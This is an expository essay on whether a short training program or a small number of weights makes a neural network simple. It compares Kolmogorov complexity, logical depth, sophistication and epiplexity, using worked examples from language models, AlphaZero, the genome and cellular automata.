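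Aaronson also considered the bolder idea that size might explain why the table isn't intelligent. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while a program that works out its answers might grow much more slowly. Perhaps a system counts as intelligent only if it produces its behaviour without exponential resources. Aaronson found this interesting but didn't endorse it. One difficulty is that a growth rate describes how size changes as conversations get longer, so it doesn't directly classify a single machine built for a one-hour conversation.

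V4-Pro has 1.6 × 10¹² weights, so it can't contain a separate row for each of 10⁴⁷ contexts. It has to use shared weights to produce its answers for different contexts. It is therefore wrong to call a language model a giant lookup table if that means a table of all possible contexts.

A weaker version of the claim that a language model is a lookup table could still be right, because even a simple table can share numbers between contexts. A table with one row for each possible last token would need just 50,257 rows to give an answer for all 10⁴⁷ of GPT-2's ten-token contexts. It would contain about 2.5 billion numbers, more than GPT-2 has weights, and it would predict poorly. A network's small size rules out the full table, but finding out how the network shares its weights between contexts requires examining its predictions or its mechanism.

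### Expensive, large and simple

A model can take a lot of resources to make, store or run without being complex, just as it can have a short specification without being simple.

A program can start with the number 1 and repeatedly apply a standard hash function, which scrambles its input into 256 bits, feeding each result back in 10²⁵ times. No shortcut is known, so this would take more arithmetic than training V4-Pro. But the program is simple in that it is a few lines long, does the same thing at every step and outputs 32 bytes. Logical depth, a measure based on how long a short program has to run, would probably still rank its output highly.

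If someone sets microgpt's learning rate to zero, the script still runs the forward and backward passes for every name and takes the usual minute, but the 4,192 weights are the same random numbers at the end as at the start. Training V4-Pro the same way would use about 10²⁵ FLOP without the model learning anything.

Storage is no better a guide. A file of 1.6 trillion zeros fills 3.2 terabytes at two bytes each, and one line of code can write it. If V4-Pro used those zeros as its weights, it would give every possible next token the same probability, as microgpt does when its last table is set to zero. The chips would still carry out 98 billion operations for each token, nearly all of them multiplying by zero or adding it.

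Low computation is equally weak evidence of simplicity. Reading one row from Block's table takes almost no arithmetic, although the table contains every sensible hour-long conversation.

When a developer trains and releases a very expensive model, we can reasonably guess that it learned more than a cheap one did. That guess depends on what we know about the developer's aims and tests, as well as the amount of arithmetic. Training with a learning rate of zero could use the same ten septillion operations, but the weights would never change and the model would learn nothing.

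DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash have similar designs and trained on similar amounts of text, but V4-Pro, the larger model, took about four times as much arithmetic to pretrain. In DeepSeek's own test scores for the pretrained models, published in *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Pro did far better on factual recall, with 55.2 against 30.1 on one test and 62.6 against 33.9 on another. It did little better on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with 92.6 against 90.8, and slightly worse on a Chinese mathematics test, though the maths scores were already high enough to leave limited room for improvement.

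The number of weights and the number used per token are a weaker guide to test performance when models differ in design and training data. DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion per token, both more than twice the figures for V4-Flash. V4-Flash still beat it on most of the tests, including both tests of factual recall.

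## Description length: what a short program implies about its output

An object's description length is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so the output of a short program is simple by definition. A language model's training code is short, but it needs text to produce trained weights, and the length of that text counts too.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. Running time doesn't count. Any file on a computer is a string of bits, so the definition covers texts, pictures and weights.

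A program of a few hundred characters can compute the first million digits of π, so their Kolmogorov complexity is at most a few thousand bits, although the digits take up about 415 kilobytes even when packed tightly. Changing the program to print a billion digits adds three characters.

A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, unlike the digits of π, which look just as patternless. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard counting argument. There are 2ⁿ possible records of n flips, but at most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs that are at least c bits shorter than the record, so at most one record in 2ᶜ has such a program. With c = 20, a fair coin has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a record that a program could shorten by at least 20 bits. For nearly every record, the shortest program is little more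 than "print" followed by the record itself.

Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. If y is the same record of flips with heads and tails swapped, K(x) is still about a million bits, but K(x|y) is tiny because the program only has to swap them back.

Nobody can compute K in general. The length of any program that outputs x is an upper limit on K, but a shorter program might exist. Lower limits are harder to prove. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system of proof has some number L such that no proof in the system can show that a particular string has a K above L. Finzi and colleagues put L at no more than a few thousand bits in typical cases, far below the size of any large model. So if "complex" means a high K, nobody can prove that a particular file of billions of weights is complex, though it could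 still be very probable, as it is for a long string of coin flips.

### The choice of language

K also depends on the programming language. Microgpt takes 200 lines of Python, but in a language with a built-in command for training a GPT it would take one.

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. For any two general-purpose languages, the two values of K(x) differ by at most a constant that is the same for every x. This is because a program in the first language, combined with an interpreter for that language written in the second, is a program in the second. The same holds in the other direction, so the constant is no larger than the length of the longer interpreter.

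An interpreter can be large compared with a script. Cut-down versions of Python for small devices take up a few hundred kilobytes, and the usual version with its standard library takes tens of megabytes. PyTorch adds hundreds of megabytes. These are worst cases, since a programmer can often rewrite the program so that it doesn't need the interpreter. For example, Carlini ran GPT-2 with 3,000 bytes of C and no Python.

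The constant matters most for small objects. Microgpt's weights fill 34 kilobytes, so an interpreter of a few hundred kilobytes could be larger than everything else combined, and statements about their K mean little until someone specifies the language. For a file of several gigabytes, a constant of tens of megabytes hardly matters.

### Sending data in two parts

A two-part code describes data x by first describing a model H and then describing the data with the model's help:

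length = L(H) − log₂ P(x|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and P(x|H) is the probability the model gives to the data. With a suitable code, a token to which the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is also the loss for that token in bits. So the encoded data is about as long as the total loss.

Microgpt's 32,033 names make a small example. Suppose that the receiver already has the script, that the names average seven tokens each, and that the final loss of 3.42 bits per token holds for the whole file:

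| Method | Model | Names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even guess among 27 tokens | Almost nothing | 133 kB | 133 kB |
| Microgpt, 8 bytes per weight | 34 kB | 96 kB | 129 kB |
| Microgpt, 2 bytes per weight | 8 kB | 96 kB | 104 kB |

At full precision, the weights take up nearly as much space as they save by compressing the data. Rounding each weight to two bytes makes the model worth sending, as long as the rounding doesn't raise the loss much.

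The loss determines the length of the data part but not of the model part. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that a network can reach a given loss by memorising its training data, which uses a large share of its weights, or by finding a general solution that needs few of them. Two models with the same loss and the same number of weights could therefore need descriptions of very different lengths.

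### Training as a program

The strongest argument from short code to a simple model treats training as one long calculation. The code, the text and the random seed (the number that starts the random number generator) go in, and the weights come out. A program that contains all three and runs the training is a program that outputs the weights. Therefore

K(weights) ≤ code + text + seed + constant

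where each term is the length of a description in bits, and the constant covers the instructions that join them. It is a case of a general rule that Finzi and colleagues state as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c: applying a function f to x can't add more complexity than the function itself contains, give or take a constant.

The inequality holds however many weights the network has and however long training takes. So a short specification does produce something simple in this sense, provided the specification covers everything the calculation uses, including the text.

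The argument works for microgpt. The script is about 9 kilobytes and sets its own random seed. It trains for 1,000 steps on 1,000 names, which take up about 7 kilobytes as plain text. Together, the script and names describe the 34 kilobytes of weights exactly in about 16 kilobytes, if Python is the reference language. This upper limit on description length would be almost the same for the variant with 120 billion weights if it were trained on the same names, even though its weights would fill 960 gigabytes at 8 bytes each.

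Large models train on far more text. Open-1B, from the company Gensyn, has 1.61 billion weights and trained on 400 billion tokens of web pages, code and mathematics. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, report a final training loss of 2.60 nats, or 3.75 bits, per token. At that rate the text takes

400 × 10⁹ × 3.75 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹² bits ≈ 190 gigabytes

This is a good compression, since encoding the text with a fixed 17-bit code for each token in the vocabulary would take 850 gigabytes. But the estimate is slightly too low, because a program that has to rebuild the weights can't use the finished weights to decode the text. It can instead use a prequential code, in which the partly trained model codes each new stretch of text. This adds several gigabytes because the loss was higher early in training.

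The weight file is itself a description of the weights, so it gives a second upper limit to compare with the one from training:

| | Microgpt | Open-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 9 kB | 10 MB (a generous guess) |
| Text used in training | 7 kB | 190 GB |
| Random seed | In the script | A few bytes |
| Limit from training | 16 kB | 190 GB |
| Limit from the weight file | 34 kB | 3.2 GB |

For Open-1B, the limit from training is nearly 60 times weaker than the limit from copying the file. The length of the code barely affects the training limit, which would still be about 190 gigabytes with no code and about 191 with 100 times as much.

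At 16 bits per weight and 3.75 bits per token, the training text is shorter than the weight file only if the model trains on fewer than about four tokens per weight. Open-1B trained on about 250 tokens per weight, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro trained on about 21, counting all its weights. Even if V4-Pro's text took only 2 bits per token, which is a guess, there would be about 41 bits of text for every 16-bit weight.

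The argument could still hold if the true K of the text is far below 190 gigabytes. That is possible, since 190 gigabytes is only what one fairly small model achieves, and better models predict text better. But to be smaller than the weight file, the text would have to compress to under 3.2 gigabytes, or about 0.064 bits per token. That is nearly 60 times smaller than Open-1B achieves, and there is no independent reason to expect so much compression. The argument is much stronger for a system that generates its own training data from fixed rules, such as a chess program that learns by playing itself, because there is no outside text to describe.

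### Simple relative to the text

The picture reverses for someone who already has the text:

K(weights | text) ≤ code + seed + constant

Gensyn released Open-1B's full training data and code. With 10 megabytes of code, a description of the model that takes the training text as given is about 0.3% of the size of the weight file, so the model is simple relative to that text. The programmers directly supplied very little of the information in the weights. Apart from what comes from the code and the seed, nearly all of it comes from the text.

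A low K(weights | text) means that a short program can compute the weights from the text. It implies little about how hard the weights are to understand or what they can do. An encrypted copy of the text, for example, also has a tiny K given the text, because the cipher and the key are short, but a reader without the key couldn't understand it.

Open-1B's weights are not a copy of its training text. They take up 3.2 gigabytes, so they hold at most 0.064 bits for each training token, while encoding each token with the model's help still takes about 3.75 bits. Recovering the text from the weights would take roughly another 190 gigabytes of data. Open-1B can be called a compressed version of its training data only in the sense that a summary is a compressed version of a book.

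### When the same run gives different weights

All of this assumes that the same code, text and seed always produce the same weights, which is often not true on the parallel hardware used to train large models.

The cause is rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, the coarse 16-bit format that Olmo 3 uses, adding 0.003 to 1 twice still gives 1, but adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1 + 0.006 rounds to 1.008. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split it differently. The resulting small differences grow over many training steps.

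Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, compared training on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The runs diverged even with the same software version and random seed, and with the settings meant to make results repeatable switched on. The researchers note that models trained on different GPUs can have similar overall accuracy but make very different predictions.

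The inequality for K(weights) therefore needs another term for the information required to reproduce the rounding. Srivastava and colleagues found a practical way to record this information. One GPU computes at higher precision than the final weights need and rounds after each intermediate step. Where a different GPU might round the other way, the first GPU records whether it rounded up, down or not at all. A second GPU that copies these choices ends with exactly the same weights. The method worked for training an image network with 23 million weights and for further training of a GPT-2 with 117 million. Each recorded choice has three possible values, so it adds at most 1.6 bits to the new term.

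Some of the variation can be described briefly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that with careful settings, training can usually be reproduced on one platform and software release, but generally not across different ones. *Hawkeye* (2026) presents a method that reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA GPUs bit for bit on an ordinary processor, given only the type of GPU. A chip that always rounds by the same rules adds only those rules to the description, however many times it applies them. Variation that depends on chance, such as which thread finishes first, needs a much longer description.

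Suppose chance left the last 4 of the 16 bits in each of Open-1B's weights unpredictable. Describing the exact file would then take another 0.8 gigabytes, 80 times the size of the code, even for someone who had the text. The file would be fairly complex given the text, but those bits might barely affect the predictions, in which case a short recipe would still produce another model about as good.

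Open-1B avoids this problem because Gensyn designed the run to be exactly repeatable. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum, of the training data and of the exchanges between machines. Anyone can rerun a training step on different hardware, including a single consumer GPU, and check that every bit matches. These constraints made training on the run's 48 GPUs about five times slower than a standard PyTorch version.

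The team also trained the same architecture on the same data in the same order, using PyTorch's ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Open-1B uses 8-bit arithmetic for most of its multiplications, and the two models' final losses differed by about 0.2 nats. So a description of a training run has to include the arithmetic.

### A genome and a brain

The human genome looks like a clear case of a short description that produces an enormous network. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.78 gigabytes.

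Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared a figure of this size with the brain's wiring. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections (synapses). Naming the neuron at the far end of a connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a full list would take

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460 terabytes

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. By contrast, the small worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so a table marking which pairs connect needs about 91,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million.

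Zador concluded that in large brains the genome must contain rules for wiring instead of a list of connections. He called this limit on what parents can pass on the "genomic bottleneck". A rule as short as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can define a grid of any size.

The accounting for a newborn's brain resembles the one for training:

K(wiring at birth) ≤ genome + surroundings + chance + constant

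If the surroundings and chance add little information, a genome of under a gigabyte describes brain wiring that would take 460 terabytes to list. This limit on description length is far more informative than the one for Open-1B, because the genome is much smaller than the list, whereas Open-1B's training text is much larger than its weight file. An adult's brain also reflects years of experience, which would add to the length of its description as the training text does for Open-1B.

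### Squeezing a network through a smaller one

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues, 2024) used artificial networks to test whether such a compact description can produce a network that does something useful straight away.

In one study, a small "genomic" network generated the weights of a larger one. Each neuron in the larger network had a binary label. The small network took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair filled in all the weights.

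Training alternated between the two networks. The team trained the large network on its task for a while, then trained the small network to reproduce the large network's weights. They replaced the large network's weights with the small network's approximation and started again. For recognising handwritten digits, they repeated this 500 times. They then tested the generated network without any further training:

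| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Accuracy as generated | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in 10 categories | 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10% on each task. Shuffling the generated weights of the digit network reduced its accuracy to 10%, so the small network had captured more than the general spread of the weights. On the video game BeamRider, a network with 3.3 million weights still played very well at the start after being compressed by a factor of about 3,500. A network controlling a simulated running animal was harder to compress. The main result used a factor of only 4.9, and performance declined modestly at higher factors.

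These results are direct evidence against inferring a network's complexity from its number of weights. At 4 bytes per number, the digit network takes up 2.5 megabytes, but a short program can generate it from the small network's 1,973 numbers, which take up about 8 kilobytes. The results don't show that ordinary trained networks are equally simple, because the procedure searched specifically for networks that a small one could generate. The compressed networks also performed somewhat worse on the image tasks.

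The team hoped compression would pick out features that help with related tasks, but the results were mixed. A compressed network trained on digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a network with random weights. A compressed network trained on photographs helped with learning house numbers as much as the full set of weights did, although it passed on 92 times fewer values.

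### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

The experiments support the idea of a genomic bottleneck but don't show that brains work this way. The compression factors ranged from about 5 to a few thousand, while the human brain would need a factor of several hundred thousand. The large network's training also fed directly back into the small one. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic, since what an animal learns doesn't rewrite its genes.

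The genome is also not a complete program, because it needs a living cell the way a Python script needs an interpreter. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* describes genomic "encoding" as a metaphor, because a gene reliably leads to a particular protein only in a normal environment with the right resources. We can measure microgpt's interpreter and add it to the total, but nobody has a comparable figure for a cell and its surroundings, so the 0.78 gigabytes may leave out a lot.

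A direct comparison between 460 terabytes of wiring and 3.2 gigabytes of weights is also misleading because the bits don't measure quite the same thing. Zador's 37 bits per connection record where the connection goes but not its strength. A language model's architecture already fixes the connections, so its 16 bits per weight record only their strength.

The most important difference between the genome and microgpt's code is how they were produced. Karpathy could write microgpt without looking at any of the names, which were supplied later as data. Evolution shaped the genome over hundreds of millions of years, through the lives and deaths of what Zador estimates were quadrillions of individuals. He describes this as a slow way of extracting regularities from the world, and suggests that training an artificial network corresponds to evolution as well as to learning within one lifetime. On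 that view, a genome already contains some of what a language model has to learn from its training text, so it is more like the small network in the 2024 experiments after training than like a handwritten script. Less than a gigabyte of DNA can help produce a capable animal, but that is no reason to think a few hundred lines of code could produce a capable language model without the text.

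## Short programs that need long computation

A short program can produce a capable chess player without learning from any text. DeepMind's AlphaZero starts with random weights and the rules of chess. Its network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses those numbers to look ahead and choose a move. AlphaZero plays games against itself this way, and training then adjusts the weights so that the network better predicts the moves the search chose and the results of the games. The cycle repeats with the improved network.

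The trained network played better than any human. Finzi and colleagues put its size at tens of millions of weights, which would fill tens of megabytes at two bytes each, and the rules of chess at a few hundred bytes. With no outside text to describe, the limit on the weights' Kolmogorov complexity is

K(weights) ≤ rules + code + seed + constant

If the code takes 100 kilobytes, a generous guess, this limit is hundreds of times smaller than the weight file. Self-play requires many random choices, but a random number generator can produce them all from one short seed. If the run is exactly repeatable, as Open-1B's was, the description needs only the code and the seed.

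So the weights are simple in Kolmogorov's sense. But they contain a great deal of knowledge about chess that nobody can get just by reading the rules, such as which openings work and when a knight is worth more than a bishop. Getting from the rules to the weights took thousands of hours on specialised chips. K does not include this computation because it does not measure running time.

### Logical depth

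The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of the missing work. In a passage that *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes, he wrote that the "logical depth" of a string should reflect the work needed "to expose its buried redundancy". Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, use this version of the definition:

depth_c(x) = the shortest running time of any program that outputs x and is at most K(x) + c bits long

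The allowance c matters because the shortest program might take a billion years to run when a program one bit longer finishes in a second. In that case, the string isn't deep.

A million zeros have little logical depth because a tiny program prints them quickly. A million coin flips also have little, because their shortest program contains the whole sequence and prints it, but their Kolmogorov complexity (K) is as high as possible. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) gives this difference as a reason to prefer logical depth as a measure of organisation, for example when explaining what has increased over the history of life on Earth.

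Antunes and colleagues give an example of a deep string. It has one bit for each of the 1,048,575 possible programs shorter than 20 bits. The bit is 1 if the program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. No general method can tell which programs stop, but the number of 1s is below 2²⁰, so it fits in 20 bits. Given that number, a short program can run all 1,048,575 programs side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest will never stop. The million-bit string therefore has a description of about 20 bits plus some fixed instructions. The short program must run until the slowest of the stopping programs finishes, and this time grows faster than any computable function as the limit on program length increases.

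A string can't be deep if a program that prints it directly is about as short as one that computes it. The 32 bytes left after 10²⁵ rounds of a hash function are shallow, because the code for the hash function is longer than 32 bytes. If the program then output a megabyte of further hashes, that megabyte would probably be deep.

The same point limits what we can learn about language models from depth. Training Open-1B took a long computation, but the training program, including the training text, is far longer than the weight file, so its running time doesn't count towards the depth of the weights unless the text has a much shorter description. AlphaZero's training program is much shorter than its weight file, so its running time could count.

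Depth also depends on the machine. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) points out that a change of machine can multiply a string's depth by a constant factor but only adds a constant to K. Nobody can compute depth in general, so researchers sometimes use the time a computer takes to decompress a file as a rough substitute. Even an exact value would measure only time, so a string can be deep and still contain nothing worth learning, as the megabyte of hashes does.

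### Adding the logarithm of time

The computer scientist Leonid Levin combined length and time in one number:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ time(p) over all programs p that output x

Here |p| is the length of the program in bits, and time(p) is the number of steps it takes. If a 3,000-bit program computes digits of π in 10¹² steps, the Kt of those digits is at most about 3,040, since log₂ 10¹² is about 40.

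Kt uses the logarithm of the running time because of how long it takes to find a program by trial and error. There are about 2^l programs of length l, so running each for t steps takes roughly 2^l × t steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that is l + log₂ t. One extra bit of length therefore increases the search time as much as doubling the running time does. Unlike K, Kt is computable in principle, because printing the string directly sets an upper limit on Kt, which leaves only a finite number of programs and running times to check.

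The weakness of Kt is that time hardly affects it. The 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations of V4-Pro's pretraining would add only 83 bits, about ten typed characters. AlphaZero's weights would still have a Kt close to the length of its code. Random strings also score highest on Kt, as they do on K.

### Separating the pattern from the noise

Sophistication, which the mathematician Moshe Koppel introduced in the 1980s, measures how much of a string's description is pattern. It splits the description into a program p, which captures the regularities, and data d, which supplies the remaining details:

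soph_c(x) = the length of the shortest p such that p outputs x when given some d, and |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c

The program p must also stop on every d. Otherwise, p could always be a small interpreter for a programming language and d could be the entire program for x, so every string would have the same tiny sophistication.

A string might record a million flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A short p can specify that 90% of the flips are heads, and d can then specify which such string it is. Each flip carries 0.469 bits of information, so d takes about 469,000 bits. K is about the same, but the string's sophistication is very low because nearly all of those bits are noise.

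Sophistication separates the two parts as intended, but examples of highly sophisticated strings are hard to find. Mathematicians have proved that such strings exist, but a string's sophistication can't be much larger than its K, so by Chaitin's theorem no one can prove that a particular string has a sophistication above a few thousand bits. The measure can also be unstable. Antunes and colleagues proved that for infinitely many strings, raising the allowance c by a small fixed amount, whatever the string's length, reduces sophistication by at least three quarters of that length.

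They also found that sophistication is closely linked to logical depth. To compare a time with a length, they replaced each running time with the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long before stopping. On this scale, depth and sophistication differ by an amount that grows at most logarithmically with the string's length. A highly sophisticated string therefore takes an extremely long time to compute from its shortest description. Any string that a short program produces, including AlphaZero's weights, has low sophistication.

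### Four strings of a million bits

Conway's Game of Life is a useful test for all three measures. Each cell in its grid is either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules fit in a sentence, but they produce oscillating patterns, patterns called gliders that travel across the grid, and "guns" that fire streams of gliders.

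Suppose a small starting pattern keeps a 1,000 by 1,000 grid changing for a million steps, and the string is the final grid. The table compares this string with zeros, coin flips and the output of a pseudorandom generator, which expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits that look like coin flips. The program lengths are rough guesses, and everything calculated from them is an upper limit.

| String | Program length | Running time | Kt | Sophistication |
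|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 100 bits | 10⁶ steps | 120 bits | Tiny |
| Coin flips | 1,000,100 bits | 10⁶ steps | 1,000,120 bits | Tiny |
| Pseudorandom output | 5,000 bits | 10⁷ steps | 5,023 bits | At most about 5,000 bits |
| Game of Life grid | 5,000 bits | 10¹² steps | 5,040 bits | At most about 5,000 bits |

Only logical depth clearly distinguishes the Game of Life grid, and only if no program of similar length can produce it much faster than by simulating every step. The grid's Kt is just 17 bits higher than that of the pseudorandom output. Depth also depends on which part of the game's history the string records. A record of every step would contain 10¹² bits and take about as many steps to compute as to print, so for its length it would be no deeper than a string of zeros.

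A post on Aaronson's blog, *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, notes that a program of about log(t) bits can compute the state of such a system after t steps, but its running time grows with t. If we rule out slow programs, the shortest one left gets longer as the system runs. With a limit of 10⁹ steps, for example, no program could simulate the million steps of the game directly. A program that met the limit would have to describe the final grid in some other way, probably with many more bits. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) describes a measure built on this idea, called computational depth, which is the length of the shortest program that meets a time limit, minus K.

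The generator of the pseudorandom output is fast, so the shortest program that produces the output within the time limit is still about 5,000 bits long. But someone who sees the output without the seed can't predict the next bit any better than a coin flip, so the string is effectively random to that person.

Finzi and colleagues show that putting a time limit on sophistication doesn't work either. Let p be a program that runs d for a fixed number of steps and outputs 0 if d hasn't finished by then. This p always stops, so it meets Koppel's condition. For any string, d can be the shortest program that outputs it within the time limit, and p is the same short program each time. Every string therefore has about the same sophistication, whatever its structure.

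### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues solve this problem by describing a whole distribution of possible data instead of a single string. Let X be a dataset drawn at random from some source, and let T be a limit on computation. A candidate model is a program P that can do two things within the limit: generate samples, and calculate the probability it gives to any particular dataset. The best model is

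P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where E means the average over the datasets the source might produce. The two terms are the halves of a two-part code, and each has a name:

- epiplexity is S_T(X) = |P*|, the length of the best model
- time-bounded entropy is H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the information that still looks random to that model.

Suppose three programs could model a source of million-bit datasets. The figures here are made up:

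| Program | Length | Data given the program | Total | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every bit as a coin flip | 100 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,100 bits | 10⁶ |
| Use a catalogue of common patterns | 50,000 bits | 300,000 bits | 350,000 bits | 10⁹ |
| Simulate the source exactly | 2,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 3,000 bits | 10¹² |

With a limit of 10⁷ steps, only the coin-flip program is fast enough, so epiplexity is 100 bits. With 10¹⁰ steps, the catalogue gives the shortest total, and epiplexity rises to 50,000 bits. With 10¹³ steps, the simulation gives the shortest total, and epiplexity falls to 2,000 bits. Raising the limit can never lengthen the shortest total, but it can lengthen or shorten the model part.

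### Why pseudorandom output has little to learn

For an observer with unlimited time, the output of the pseudorandom generator contains only the 256 bits of its seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that it looks almost completely random to an observer limited to polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data:

n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c

S ≤ c + nε

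Here n is the length of the output, c is a constant, and ε is the largest advantage that any fast test has in distinguishing the output from coin flips. For a million-bit output and an ε of one in a billion, time-bounded entropy would be more than 999,997 bits, and epiplexity would be little more than c. The theorem covers families of generators with increasingly long seeds, so these figures only show the scale.

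A 5,000-bit program can generate the output, but no short model captures it, because a model also has to calculate the probability of a given string. To do that for a generator, the model would have to work out which seeds, if any, produce that string. It can't try all 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds, and if the generator is secure, there is no faster way.

The proof turns any successful model into a test that would break the generator. Suppose a fast model could usually code the generator's output in 10 fewer bits than n. It would have to give each of those strings a probability of at least 2^−(n−10). Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(n−10) strings, about one in a thousand of all n-bit strings, can have a probability that high. Checking whether a string is among them would separate the generator's output from true coin flips, which no fast test can do if the generator is secure. Adding up the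 possible savings of every size shows that the average saving is at most about one bit plus nε.

Encoding an n-bit string with a model that treats every string as equally likely takes only n + c bits, including the model. Nearly all of those bits have to be entropy, so hardly any are left for epiplexity. The result assumes that secure pseudorandom generators exist, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved.

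It also shows that a short function can't add much Kolmogorov complexity (K) but can add a great deal of time-bounded entropy. The generator turns 256 bits into nearly a million.

### Three rules for a row of cells

A pseudorandom generator creates entropy but no structure. To find out whether a simple calculation can also create structure for a model to learn, Finzi and colleagues turned to elementary cellular automata. These are like a one-dimensional Game of Life. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so eight bits specify a rule:

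| Neighbourhood | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 54 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For each rule, the team trained GPT-style networks to read a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. They first ran the rule on random rows for 1,000 steps so that the inputs showed its typical behaviour. The networks had one to nine layers and widths from 16 to 512. The team estimated epiplexity and entropy for a dataset of 100 million output tokens. The loss curves for the three rules looked completely different.

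For rule 15, the loss fell quickly to its lowest possible value, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. The rule is easy because, as the table shows, each new cell is the opposite of its old left neighbour, so the row moves one place to the right and flips at each step. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, and if the row wraps around at the ends, the answer is the input moved 48 places to the right.

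Rules 30 and 54 differ in only two of their eight bits. For rule 30, the loss did not fall. Entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was close to zero, as with the pseudorandom generator. For rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly with more training compute. Entropy was moderate and epiplexity was high, because the networks kept learning regularities.

This is good evidence that the length of a source's rule is a poor guide to how much a network will learn from its output. The result for rule 30 needs more careful interpretation, because an ordinary program can predict that rule's output perfectly by applying the rule 48 times to 64 cells, which takes 3,072 table lookups. Finzi and colleagues describe the output as intractable to predict with limited computation, but their largest network has about 28 million weights, so it uses roughly 3.6 billion operations on the same 64 cells. Under the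 formal definition, if that much computation is allowed, the best model for all three rules is a short program that leaves no entropy.

The networks failed on rule 30 for a different reason. Training didn't produce a network that could fit 48 steps, each of which depends on the last, into at most nine layers. The estimates therefore measure what this kind of network can learn to predict in one pass, and the structure found in rule 54 is relative to such a network. Finzi and colleagues list the restriction to one architecture and one training method among their sources of error, but expect it to have little effect in most cases. They also mention that the definition could use a narrower class of models, such as those a given training procedure can reach, and that version fits these experiments better.

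### When more compute makes the model simpler

A network that can't simulate a rule step by step may still learn shortcuts. In the Game of Life, a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If nothing is in its way, a program that recognises a glider can work out that it will be 1,000 cells further along after 4,000 steps, without simulating the steps in between. But the program needs descriptions of the glider, other common patterns and what happens when they collide, which makes it much longer than the rules of the game.

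Finzi and colleagues call this emergence and define it by comparing two observers, one with much more computation than the other. Both need models of about the same length to predict a single step. To predict many steps, the weaker observer needs a longer model than the stronger one, and the difference grows without limit as the system gets bigger. They haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, but they looked for the same effect in rule 54.

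This time the networks had to predict the row after 64 steps. One type predicted the final row directly. The other, which the team called "looped", predicted a series of intermediate rows first. The team counted these intermediate rows in both the description length and the compute.

As compute increased, the direct model gave shorter total descriptions of the data, and its epiplexity rose. It seemed to be learning more about the moving patterns in rule 54 and their collisions. The looped model did worse at low compute, but beyond a certain threshold it did better, and both its total description length and its epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think it had learned the short brute-force solution of applying the rule a few steps at a time. That is likely, but they inferred it from the description lengths and didn't look inside the network.

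Of the looped versions tested, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 stages, only the one with 16 helped, probably because each of its stages has fewer steps to predict. Each stage covers four steps, so a cell depends on nine earlier cells, which have 512 possible combinations. With 8 stages, each covers eight steps, so a cell depends on 17 earlier cells, which have 131,072 combinations. When a model predicts all 64 steps at once, a cell depends on the whole row, which has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations.

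Although the source was the same eight-bit rule throughout, a network that couldn't carry out the simulation needed a longer description to predict it well than a network that could. A simple source can therefore require a complex model if limited computation forces the model to rely on shortcuts.

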